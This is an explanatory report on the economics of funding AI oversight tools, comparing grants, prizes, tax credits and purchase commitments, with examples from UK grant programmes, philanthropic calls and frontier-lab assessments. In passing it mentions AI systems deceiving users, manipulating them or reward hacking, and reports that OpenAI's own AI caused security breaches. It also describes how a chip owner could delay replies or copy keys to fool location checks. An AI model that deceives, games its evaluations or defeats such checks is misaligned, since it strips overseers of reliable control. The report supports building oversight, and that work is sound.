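# Incentives for Building AI Oversight Tools: Grants, Prizes, Tax Credits and Purchase Commitments

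## What are AI oversight tools, and why would anyone need to subsidise them?

An AI oversight tool is a product, method or device that lets people inside or outside an AI company test, monitor, understand, verify or limit AI systems, or detect their output. Examples include a test of whether a chatbot will deceive its user, software that monitors an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks largely by itself) while it works, and a meter on a data centre's power supply. AI companies build some of these tools for themselves. Start-ups, non-profit groups and universities build others, and they need someone to pay for the work.

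Ordinary customers pay for many AI oversight tools. Where they do not, a government, foundation or company can offer a subsidy. Push funding, such as a grant or a research tax credit, pays for effort before anyone knows the result. Pull funding, such as a prize or a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, pays only when somebody delivers. The better choice depends partly on how well the funder can describe the desired result in advance. The case for either rests on the claim that the market alone would supply too few of these tools, and that claim is much stronger for some tools than for others.

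### Five kinds of tool

Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI model can do, or tends to do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run many of these tests themselves and sometimes let outsiders in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan for its staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI, checking how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Governments use evaluations too, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous capabilities.

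Monitoring tools are used after release, when an AI system is doing real work. *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a start-up whose product supervises AI agents in real time. Haize Labs, another start-up, sold large companies software that stress-tests an AI system and then monitors it in production. Most buyers are businesses that use AI in their own operations and worry about what it might do there.

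Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the causes of its behaviour. In September 2026 Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's training pipeline to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and then test targeted fixes. Goodfire could do this as an outsider because Ai2 publishes its materials. For a commercial model, it would need the developer's cooperation, so the natural buyers are the few companies that train models.

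Synthetic media detectors identify images, sound or text generated by AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists algorithms that identify and label such content on platforms in real time. Security firms or platforms could build these detectors. The likely customers are platforms and news organisations, and usually not the people whose faces or voices have been faked.

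Then there is AI verification technology: hardware or software that lets one party check another's claims about how it uses its AI computing power. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes four approaches in a 2026 report on automated AI research:

- Meters attached to a data centre record limited signals, such as power draw, from which an inspector can infer what type of work the chips are doing.
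- Secure mechanisms inside the chips support claims about their use without exposing private data.
- Spot checks re-run a small sample of a data centre's work to see whether it matches what the operator declared.
- A trusted AI system inspects confidential records, gives only a minimal answer (for instance, that nobody breached the agreement), and then wipes its memory.

Chip designers, data-centre operators and small engineering firms could build these tools. The main buyers would be governments or rival companies that had agreed to some limit on AI development and wanted proof that the others were keeping to it.

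### Why a market may supply too few

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients bear the loss, though they had no part in the sale of the model. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers bear only some of the potential costs of the risks from general-purpose AI, which weakens their incentive to spend on protection.

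Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, set out a formula that shows where the hospital drops out of the calculation. They write the value of an AI investment to a firm as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the firm's expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the firm dislikes that variation. E(X) and σ(X) cover only the firm's own money, so harm to outsiders affects RAV only if a court, a regulator or an insurer makes the firm pay for it. Until then, a tool that would have protected the hospital adds almost nothing to RAV, however much it is worth to the hospital.

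Oversight methods can also be hard to sell because others can copy them. A good method for catching deceptive models is useful to every developer, and one company's use of it doesn't limit another's. Once its inventor publishes it, nobody needs to pay for it. These two properties make the method a public good, which private suppliers tend to underproduce. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a proposal for government insurance against AI disasters, classes safety research as a public good and infers that developers face a coordination problem, since each can wait for another to fund the work. Making developers legally liable for harm would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a small group of companies would still need to coordinate, though that is far fewer parties than all the potential victims. An inventor could keep the method secret and charge for it, but outsiders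 have less reason to trust a safety test that they cannot inspect.

Suppliers of tools that only frontier developers can use face a further problem, which is that they have few potential customers. Each of those developers is big enough to build its own version, and a supplier that loses one customer may lose much of its income. Some tools also have no customers until a rule creates demand, because nobody needs a device to prove compliance with a limit that doesn't exist yet.

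The case for subsidising an AI oversight tool has to show that the tool's value to society exceeds its cost, while its value to any likely buyer does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes investment in AI capabilities as still outpacing safety efforts. That gap does not by itself show that safety gets too little money, just as a car costing more than its brakes does not show that the brakes are too cheap.

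### Tools that already sell

Many monitoring and security products fail that test, because the buyer bears the harm when they are missing. A company whose AI agent could leak customer records or delete a database has good reason to buy protection. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) reports surging demand in the first half of the year for products that secure AI applications and agents. Investors have responded to this demand. HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems while they run, raised $100 million in September (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Pretxt, the start-up that supervises agents, had $5 million in funding when it launched in November.

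Larger software companies have been buying such firms. In August 2026 Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance functions to its platform for building AI software (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). The legal-AI company Harvey bought Guardrails AI in September. The $550 million in the title of Stanciuc's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (2026) is the amount Harvey raised, not the price it paid for Guardrails AI.

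Haize Labs also found a buyer that month. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) describes a firm that had worked with frontier developers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Its new owner, Beacon, runs 45 software companies whose customers range "from campgrounds to construction companies", and the Haize team will now do applied AI research for them. Beacon did not disclose the price. The deal is good evidence that people with these skills can find private money, though in this case the money moved a team from frontier models to everyday business software.

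These funding rounds and acquisitions help in judging additionality, the work that happens only because of an incentive. A government that paid HiddenLayer to develop a product its investors already expected it to build would get very little for the money. The deals don't prove that the products work or sell well, because a funding round reflects what investors expect and an acquirer may mainly want the staff.

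Interpretability once looked like a safer candidate for subsidy because it is closer to basic research, but developers will evidently consider paying a great deal for it once their own systems have embarrassed them. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered buying the start-up Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The episode also shows a problem with a market that has few buyers. Goodfire already had backing from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and is now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. If OpenAI had bought it, the public would have lost an independent examiner.

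The assessments are voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that no one was forcing OpenAI to admit the four groups, and that the company presents this as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. He also objects that the evaluators get less access than Altman had pledged, which was the same access as an employee. This kind of demand exists, but the company being assessed decides how extensive the assessment is.

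### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Most businesses rent an AI model from a provider rather than train their own, and build a product on it. The incentive to make the product safe is therefore split between two companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this split with a game-theoretic model in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

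The game has four steps. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, and this training helps every firm. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally chooses how much to produce. The training a firm adds helps only that firm.

In the basic version, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It gains from safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms, so it can charge them more. But bargaining splits that extra value, so the provider bears the whole cost of its safety training and collects only part of the return. This can greatly weaken its incentive. Suppose the subscription fee is flat, the provider captures half of the value at stake, and its training data transfer moderately well (0.5) to the firms' tasks. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then collects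 about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit, provided the firms still do some safety training of their own. The firms would jointly gain by paying for more, but each negotiates its own fee, and does so after the provider has invested.

Competition pushes the travel agencies the other way. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling moderately similar services (a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one firm's costs raises its own profit 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's. The spending is too high for shareholders, but the result gives no reason to think that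 customers get more safety than they need, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

The model also shows that subsidising the provider may not make the chatbots any safer. A firm's effective stock of safety data is k + n^ρ, where k is the amount it collects itself, n is the amount the provider collects, and ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's less specific data. Each firm tops up the provider's data to reach a target total. If a government subsidises the provider while the firms are still topping up, they cut k by exactly the amount that n^ρ rises, so the total stays the same. Subsidising the firms does raise the total in that situation, while subsidising the provider raises it only once the firms have stopped collecting their own data. A subsidy to the provider may still help with the firms' failure to fund it jointly.

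Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors that become rarer with more training data, and it assumes that no firm gains enough from AI to drive the others out. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure what companies spend. It therefore supports leaving much of the work on bad chatbot advice to the market, but it excludes catastrophic risks, such as disasters whose cost would exceed anything a travel agency or an AI company could lose.

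### Verification, where the buyers are missing

AI verification is the clearest case of a tool without a market. IFP considers none of the four approaches mature and puts the field at barely 50 people worldwide, "by some optimistic measures". In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton gives a lower figure of about 15 full-time engineers in fewer than a dozen projects. Milton estimates that total spending to date on technical verification research aimed at international coordination is less than £15 million, and possibly only £5–10 million.

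Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and describes the article as "talking our own book". A supplier who wants public funding has a motive to present the field as small and cheap to lead. Still, the two head counts are compatible, since one covers people of all kinds and the other only full-time engineers, and even the larger count is small. The cost of equipment is part of the problem. IFP estimates that an ideal AI hardware cluster for prototyping might cost tens of millions of dollars, which may be more than the whole field has ever spent.

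A deeper problem is that governments would buy verification devices to police an agreement on AI, but IFP argues from the history of nuclear arms control that they often will not enter such an agreement until they can verify it. Suppliers may therefore have no buyers until the devices already exist. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing AI progress, but the letter does not commit anyone to buy such tools, so suppliers cannot borrow against it. Milton adds that every possible funder has a reason to let someone else fund the work first.

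Some private demand for these techniques may still appear. Customers could use them to confirm that a provider is running the model they paid for, and AI companies could use them to check that competitors have kept dangerous biological data out of training. But IFP considers most of the promising technologies too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. A subsidy here would probably pay for work that nobody else is about to do. It is much harder to argue this for software that guards corporate chatbots.

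Governments can increase the reward for building protective tools or raise the cost of going without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this distinction for "resilience-building measures", a wider category that includes public education and stockpiles of medicines as well as oversight tools. Its positive incentives are advance market commitments (binding promises to buy, or top up the price of, a product that meets a set standard), tax credits, public procurement and lower regulatory hurdles. Its negative incentives are liability and insurance, which determine who pays when something goes wrong. A tax credit makes a monitoring tool cheaper to develop, but the hospital still bears its own loss. Liability makes the developer pay for that loss, and an insurer can then charge the developer less for using tools that make the loss less likely.

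## When is it better to pay for effort, and when for results?

A patent lets an inventor charge a monopoly price for some years, which is often enough of a reward when the product has customers. A patent is worth very little for a tool without buyers, such as most AI verification devices, so whoever wants it built has to pay for either the work or the result.

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) credits Wright with the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on who knows what. If everyone knew the cost and value of every project, a public funder could pick the best ones and pay on delivery, but researchers usually know more than the funder. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) describes Wright's model as one in which all the competing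 teams have the same idea, any attempt may fail, and only the funder is uninformed.

Maurer and Scotchmer also consider ideas that occur to only one person. A funder can announce a prize only for something it knows it needs, so a researcher who notices a problem that nobody else has noticed must persuade a grant-maker or hope for a reward afterwards.

### How a prize sorts the teams

In a hypothetical example, an attempt to build a monitoring device costs $2 million, and a funder offers a $5 million prize for a device that works. One team privately knows that it has a 50% chance of success. Its expected winnings are $2.5 million, more than its costs, so it enters. Another team knows that its chance is only 10%, so it expects to win $0.5 million and stays out. A team breaks even at a 40% chance, which is the cost divided by the prize.

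A grant-maker who reads two equally confident proposals may fund both, for $4 million. If the attempts are independent, the weak team's $2 million raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 55%. The prize avoids that expense without anyone having to judge the teams. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part I*, Kremer (2001) similarly argues that vaccine developers who are paid only for success have a strong reason to choose projects that might work. He thinks direct government funding may still suit basic research.

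If the funder could recognise the strong team, a grant would cost $2 million. The prize costs $2.5 million on average for the same 50% chance of success, so not knowing which team is strong costs the funder an extra $500,000 on average.

Prizes also have to cover the cost of failed attempts. Maurer and Scotchmer cite an industry estimate that fewer than one in five attempts to develop a drug succeeds, so the reward for a successful drug must be at least five times the average cost of an attempt. If the best team in the example had a 10% chance, the prize would have to be at least $20 million. The funder therefore has to estimate what the research will cost to set a large enough prize. At $3 million, the strong team would expect to win $1.5 million, less than its $2 million cost, and wouldn't enter. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) lists not needing to estimate research costs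 as an advantage of prizes, but this is true only of the budget for each project.

### What keeps good teams out

The strong team may not have $2 million. It could offer an investor a share of the prize in return for funding, but the investor would then face the grant-maker's problem of telling a team with a 50% chance of success from one with a 10% chance.

The team may also dislike risk. Entering means an even chance of losing $2 million or gaining $3 million, which is a good bet for a large company but a frightening one for a small non-profit. Economists often assume that the value people put on wealth rises with its logarithm, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Under that assumption, the team will enter only if it starts with more than $6 million.

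Other entrants reduce a team's chances of winning further. Suppose a second team, using a different approach, also has a 50% chance of building the device, and each is equally likely to win if both succeed. Each team's chance of winning falls to 37.5%, and its expected winnings to about $1.9 million, so neither will enter if it expects the other to. Yet two attempts would give the funder a 75% chance of getting the device.

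A bigger prize solves this but can attract too many teams. If the device is worth $20 million to society and any number of such teams could enter, the best number is three, because a fourth would cost $2 million and add only $1.25 million of expected value. A $7 million prize attracts three teams, but a $20 million prize, the full value of the device, attracts nine, which spend $18 million between them. To attract the right number, the funder has to know the teams' costs and chances of success, information that a prize was supposed to make unnecessary. Maurer and Scotchmer find that patents can likewise attract too many or too few competitors. They conclude that if everyone knows the possible approaches, a public funder does better to choose some of them and pay for those.

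A prize may also attract a higher-cost team instead of a lower-cost one. In Maurer and Scotchmer's example, a prize is worth $100, and one firm can deliver for $60 and another for $70. Only one will enter, because an even chance of winning $100 is worth $50, which is less than either firm's costs. If the $70 firm commits first, the $60 firm stays out.

### Effort the funder cannot see

A team competing for a prize has a reason to work hard, while a team with a grant already has the money. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that grants work because researchers want the next one. If the funder cuts off anyone who fails to deliver, a researcher will do the work as long as

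c ≤ (λ / r) · (g − c)

where c is the cost of a project, g is the grant for it, λ is the number of fundable ideas the researcher has each year, and r is the rate at which the researcher discounts future income. Take a $2 million project, a grant of $2.2 million and a discount rate of 10%. The researcher must expect at least one fundable idea a year. If the researcher doubts that the funder will last and discounts at 50%, the number rises to five. The threat therefore works better on an established laboratory than on a start-up that plans to apply once. The formula also assumes that honest researchers don't fail by accident. If they do, the funder has to look at their record of successes as well.

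Rietzke and Chen (2019), in *Push or Pull*, distinguish hidden effort from hidden ability. In their model, a team's chance of success is its ability multiplied by its effort and by a term that rises with its investment in things like equipment. The funder can always observe the investment. If the funder can also see ability but not effort, the best scheme is a prize equal to the result's full value to the funder, combined with an entry fee. If the funder can see effort but not ability, the best scheme is a grant, because a prize big enough to motivate a weak team overpays a strong one, which is more likely to win it, whereas a grant is worth the same to both.

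The earlier example used a prize because ability was hidden. Rietzke and Chen's result differs because their grants cover only part of the cost and their teams also gain something of their own from success. Suppose success would bring a team $3 million in sales. The 50% team expects $1.5 million from this and the 10% team $0.3 million. A grant of $0.6 million leaves each to pay the other $1.4 million, so only the 50% team accepts. A team building a verification device that has no buyers would need some other stake in its success, such as reputation or a belief in the cause, or else a prize.

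When effort and ability are both hidden, Rietzke and Chen find that the most able teams should always receive a prize, which usually grows with their ability, while some weaker teams should receive only a grant. They cite some evidence that sharing costs helps to select good projects. In a US health research programme for small businesses, recipients who added their own money were significantly more likely to bring a product to market. But the US National Science Foundation restricted cost-sharing after concerns that it favoured researchers who had more capital but less valuable projects.

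Prizes work only if someone can check the result. Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish between what a funder can observe and what it can prove in court. If a court can't verify the quality of a device, the funder could reject a good one to save money, and teams that foresee this won't start. The funder can instead promise to give the whole prize to the best entry, whatever its quality. It then can't save money by rejecting good work, but it may have to reward poor work.

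### Delaney's case for prizes in AI safety

Delaney's *AI safety prizes*, a blog post from July 2026, applies much of this reasoning to AI. He thinks prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, when a solution is easy to verify, and when the funder wants publicity and can get it. The last condition adds a factor to the economic models, because people will put in more effort than the money alone would justify if winning brings prestige. A public prize is a poor fit for sensitive areas, where publicity is unwelcome. He considers verification technology the most promising subject for a prize and is pessimistic about writing a detailed technical prize for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

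His main worry is a badly written win condition, the test that decides who gets paid. Entrants will aim to pass the test rather than serve its purpose. For example, if a prize for detecting fake images used a fixed set of pictures, a team could win with software that fails on pictures from the next image generator. A panel of experts could judge more flexibly, but this takes up their time, and entrants may learn to impress the panel. In a 2022 preliminary investigation of a large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities raised the related concern that people may never enter if they can't tell what a winning proposal requires.

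Even a well-written prize can draw researchers away from more important work. It also gives them a reason to keep early results and failed attempts secret, so rival teams repeat the same steps. In the 1960s Soviet nuclear fusion scientists got promising results from a type of reactor called a tokamak, and by 1972 researchers elsewhere had completed or begun at least 17 of their own. Maurer and Scotchmer suggest that private competitors might have suppressed results like the Soviet ones to protect their lead.

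Secrecy matters a great deal for interpretability research, where groups often build on each other's methods, but less for a power meter with a published specification. Whoever offers a prize for the meter still has to find entrants, though, and Austin, a commenter on OscarD's forum copy of the post, says prize enthusiasts underestimate how much work that takes.

### Does it pay to pay later?

Delaney also argues that prizes suit philanthropists who have grown rich from AI. If their investments are growing very fast, they can keep the prize money invested until someone wins, which he thinks could easily more than double it. A reader replied that this holds only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million in a year.

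Paying for results lets a funder keep its money invested for longer, but the funder gains from this only if its return is higher than the team's. Suppose a team has to spend $2 million now and the funder will pay in a year. If the team could have earned 10% elsewhere, it needs an expected payment of $2.2 million. A funder whose investments double each year has to set aside only $1.1 million today to cover that. If the team's money would also have doubled, the team needs $4 million, and the funder has to set aside $2 million, the same as the cost of a grant. A foundation that earns 10% would lose by waiting to pay a start-up that borrows at 30%, because it would have to set aside almost $2.4 million.

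Delaney's argument could still hold for some teams. A university group may be unable to invest in private AI companies, so the return it could earn elsewhere may be well below that of a philanthropist who owns shares in one. But the poorest teams are likely to pay the most to borrow.

The shares could also crash before anyone wins. Delaney recommends paying the prize from a fund with very little risk of bankruptcy, but such a fund would have to hold safer assets, which usually earn less, or much more money than the prize requires. Kremer argues in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines: Part II* that, with suitable legal language, a sponsor's credibility depends mainly on its rules for eligibility and price and less on whether it puts the money in a separate account. That is more reassuring for a government, which can raise taxes, than for a donor whose wealth is mostly in one company.

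Another reason to wait, according to Delaney, is that AI may later be able to help judge the entries, saving expert time that grant applications would take now. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's investment returns, but the funder still has to write the win condition before the teams begin.

### Combining the two

Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that when several firms could do the work, the best scheme generally mixes fixed payments with prizes, even if the funder already knows what the result is worth. The simplest mixture is a start-up grant followed by a prize. In the earlier example, suppose the funder replaces the $5 million prize with a $1 million grant and a $3 million prize. Each team must now put in $1 million. The strong team enters because it expects to win $1.5 million, while the weak team expects $0.3 million and stays out. The funder's expected cost is still $2.5 million,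 but a team with the risk aversion described above now needs only $2 million of its own, rather than $6 million, to find the bet worthwhile. If the grant exceeds $1.7 million, however, the weak team will enter as well.

Milestone payments reward a team at each of several steps, so it can use the money from one stage to fund the next. Each step needs its own criteria for payment, and the funder has to understand the development process well enough to choose the steps in advance. Milestones are reasonable for a device that must work first on a bench, then in a server rack and then under attack. When each step of the research depends on what the last one finds, milestones could commit the funder and the team to the wrong plan.

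A funder can also pay several teams to build prototypes and reserve the large reward for the winner. The US Air Force did this in the 1970s, after cost overruns on aircraft ordered from single suppliers. It paid two rival companies to build prototypes, then held a flight competition in which the winner's main reward was a profitable production contract. This process produced the F-16 and F-18 fighters. The companies duplicated much of each other's work, but the rivalry helped to keep quality up and costs down. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, give a theoretical reason for such arrangements. When the funder can't verify research effort and doesn't know what it will cost to put an idea into practice, the best scheme combines a cash prize with a contract to carry out the project. The contract should favour the inventor only if the innovation is valuable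 enough.

To reduce secrecy, Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found. A team that publishes halfway gives up part of its lead, so these prizes have to be worth more to the team than the lead it gives up. A larger final prize makes that lead more valuable, so the funder has to pay more for openness.

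## What have grants and free access to computing bought?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Governments, charities and AI companies contribute to it. AISI has published the fund's rules in detail, so the fund is a useful example of how a grant programme for oversight work runs.

### From the call to the final report

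The first round opened in July 2025. Researchers at universities, start-ups and non-profits in any country could send a short expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: the proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something people could use, and the team had to look able to deliver it. This first review was scheduled to take one week. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a research sponsor at the institute.

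A separate panel assessed the full proposals. The sponsor could not sit on it because sponsors might advocate for proposals they had helped to improve, the AI Security Institute explains in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover all eligible costs. Most projects should last between six months and two years. The programme pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This is still push funding, because a team recovers the costs of its planned work and earns nothing extra for an unusually good result. A team that spends £50,000 a month has to find at least that much before the first payment arrives, which is easy for a university but may be hard for a two-person start-up. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money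 back.

The recipient owns any intellectual property from the project, and the programme gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can extend that licence to others. A team that builds a monitoring tool can therefore sell it, but probably not to the British government, which may already have the right to use it. AISI expected to set the rules on publication case by case, depending on who was paying. Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, and an investor may have commercial reasons to keep results private.

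### Sums announced and sums awarded

The AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million by the awards in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the 60 projects share all of it, the average grant is £450,000.

Much of this money pays for basic research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. A Stanford team is trying to make the training of models more predictable, and will also test whether its method makes training faster, which could advance AI capabilities. Inspectors could not use any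 of this work as a tool in the near future, though tools may eventually depend on it.

In February 2026, the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, later described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grant schemes. In Maurer and Scotchmer's account, the hope of another grant keeps researchers working, but that hope is weaker when nobody knows whether there will be one.

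AISI's other schemes are smaller. It has given 20 Systemic Safety grants for research on protecting things like hospitals and energy grids from AI failures. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists a maximum of £200,000 per grant, so they total at most £4 million. The Challenge Fund, for research on AI security, has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It also offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum.

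The AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks applicants to the Challenge Fund to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This additionality condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because applicants know much more than the institute about what would happen without a grant.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, announced a bigger programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with £59 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. If this worked for advanced AI, a buyer could check a proof instead of trusting a developer's tests.

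Transformer also estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in this field, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a larger call for proposals and expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, also funds Transformer.

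Two older programmes, both announced in October 2023, were similar in size to AISI's smaller schemes or somewhat larger. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), with Open Philanthropy as a partner, announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists.

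### A call for hardware

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, ran a funding call aimed much more narrowly at tools. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* sought changes to AI chips, or to the software on them, that would make it easier to verify how people use the chips. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million, and the call has now closed.

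Even the lower figure would matter in this field. The higher figure, about £7.5 million, is half of Tom Milton's upper estimate of all past spending on verification research for international coordination.

The call describes one device in some detail, a system for proving where a chip is. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds puts the chip within about 500 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Longview wanted the system to locate chips to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres, enough to help enforce export controls in many cases without revealing the exact building.

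An initial prototype already existed, and the call asked for better accuracy, shorter delays and protection against someone copying the chip's secret key to another machine, which could then answer in its place. A funder could write a fairly clear test for these improvements. Other parts of the call were much more open-ended, including work on sensors that infer what a chip is doing from its power use or heat, and on enclosures that detect tampering. Longview offered to help promising applicants develop a research plan or find collaborators, which a prize sponsor would normally leave to the entrants.

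Longview also narrowed the problem by aiming to deter owners who would cheat only if they thought nobody would notice. A device can be useful against these owners even if an expert could eventually defeat it, as long as the attack is likely to leave evidence. Longview did not expect to stop a hostile state that would break the rules openly.

### The $25 billion pledge

All these sums are tiny compared with the $25 billion pledged by the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. But that pledge covers both curing diseases and "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the harm that AI might do. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the foundation's resilience work, gives only the combined total in *Resilience in the age of AI*, and no schedule more specific than "in the years ahead".

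The OpenAI Foundation gave very little to oversight before 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which shows about $41 million in grants for 2025. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in December 2025, which leaves around half a million dollars for everything else.

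Spending has since risen quickly. OpenAI said the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across health, jobs, resilience and community programmes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

Much of the OpenAI Foundation's money has gone to other causes. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 non-profits that will share $50 million. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), the first resilience grants came to more than $130 million, for biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people.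 Oversight tools belong mostly under model safety. If the four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's £27 million. The foundation would still be an important funder of oversight, with tens of millions of dollars so far.

### From awards to working tools

A list of awards can't show whether anyone uses the results. It is also too early to expect much from the Alignment Project, because a one-year project that began when AISI announced the awards would end in February 2027. Each team must then submit an evaluation report, and AISI will check whether the team delivered what it agreed to. Acceptable results include papers, code and prototypes, so a project can meet AISI's terms without producing a tool that anyone adopts.

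AISI does have tools in use, but its own staff built them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in AI models before release, and reports that safety non-profits around the world have adopted its in-house evaluation tools. This is some evidence for spending the money instead on hiring engineers to build what the institute needs. A grant-maker has to hope that an outside team's project will fit a user's needs.

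Better causal evidence comes from energy research. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied grants that the US Department of Energy gave to small firms under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. A firm could win a first grant of about $150,000 and then apply for a second of about $1 million. Officials try to choose firms that are likely to do well anyway, so comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading. Howell instead compared firms just above and just below the funding cutoff in each competition. Officials ranked the applicants and funded as many as the budget allowed. If there was money for two firms, the second and third might be almost equally good, but only the second got a grant.

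The first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and made a firm more likely to earn revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that had difficulty raising money. The second grant, though far larger, had no measurable effect on venture capital. Howell argues that the first grant helped because it paid for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology worked. The government's approval seems to have mattered much less.

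Small grants for prototypes therefore look like a good model for oversight start-ups that will eventually have customers but can't yet convince an investor. They would do less for a company like HiddenLayer, which already has investors. A grant may also get a verification device built, but while such devices have no buyers, its maker is unlikely to attract the venture capital that followed the grants Howell studied.

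AISI could make a similar comparison, because 41 of its shortlisted teams did not get an award. It would need a single ranking of the applicants, which may not exist if several funders scored them differently. If the effect were as big as Howell's, about 11 of the 60 funded teams would reach some later goal, such as raising money, compared with 4 of the other 41. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Pooling several rounds or programmes would help.

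### Computing credits and access to models

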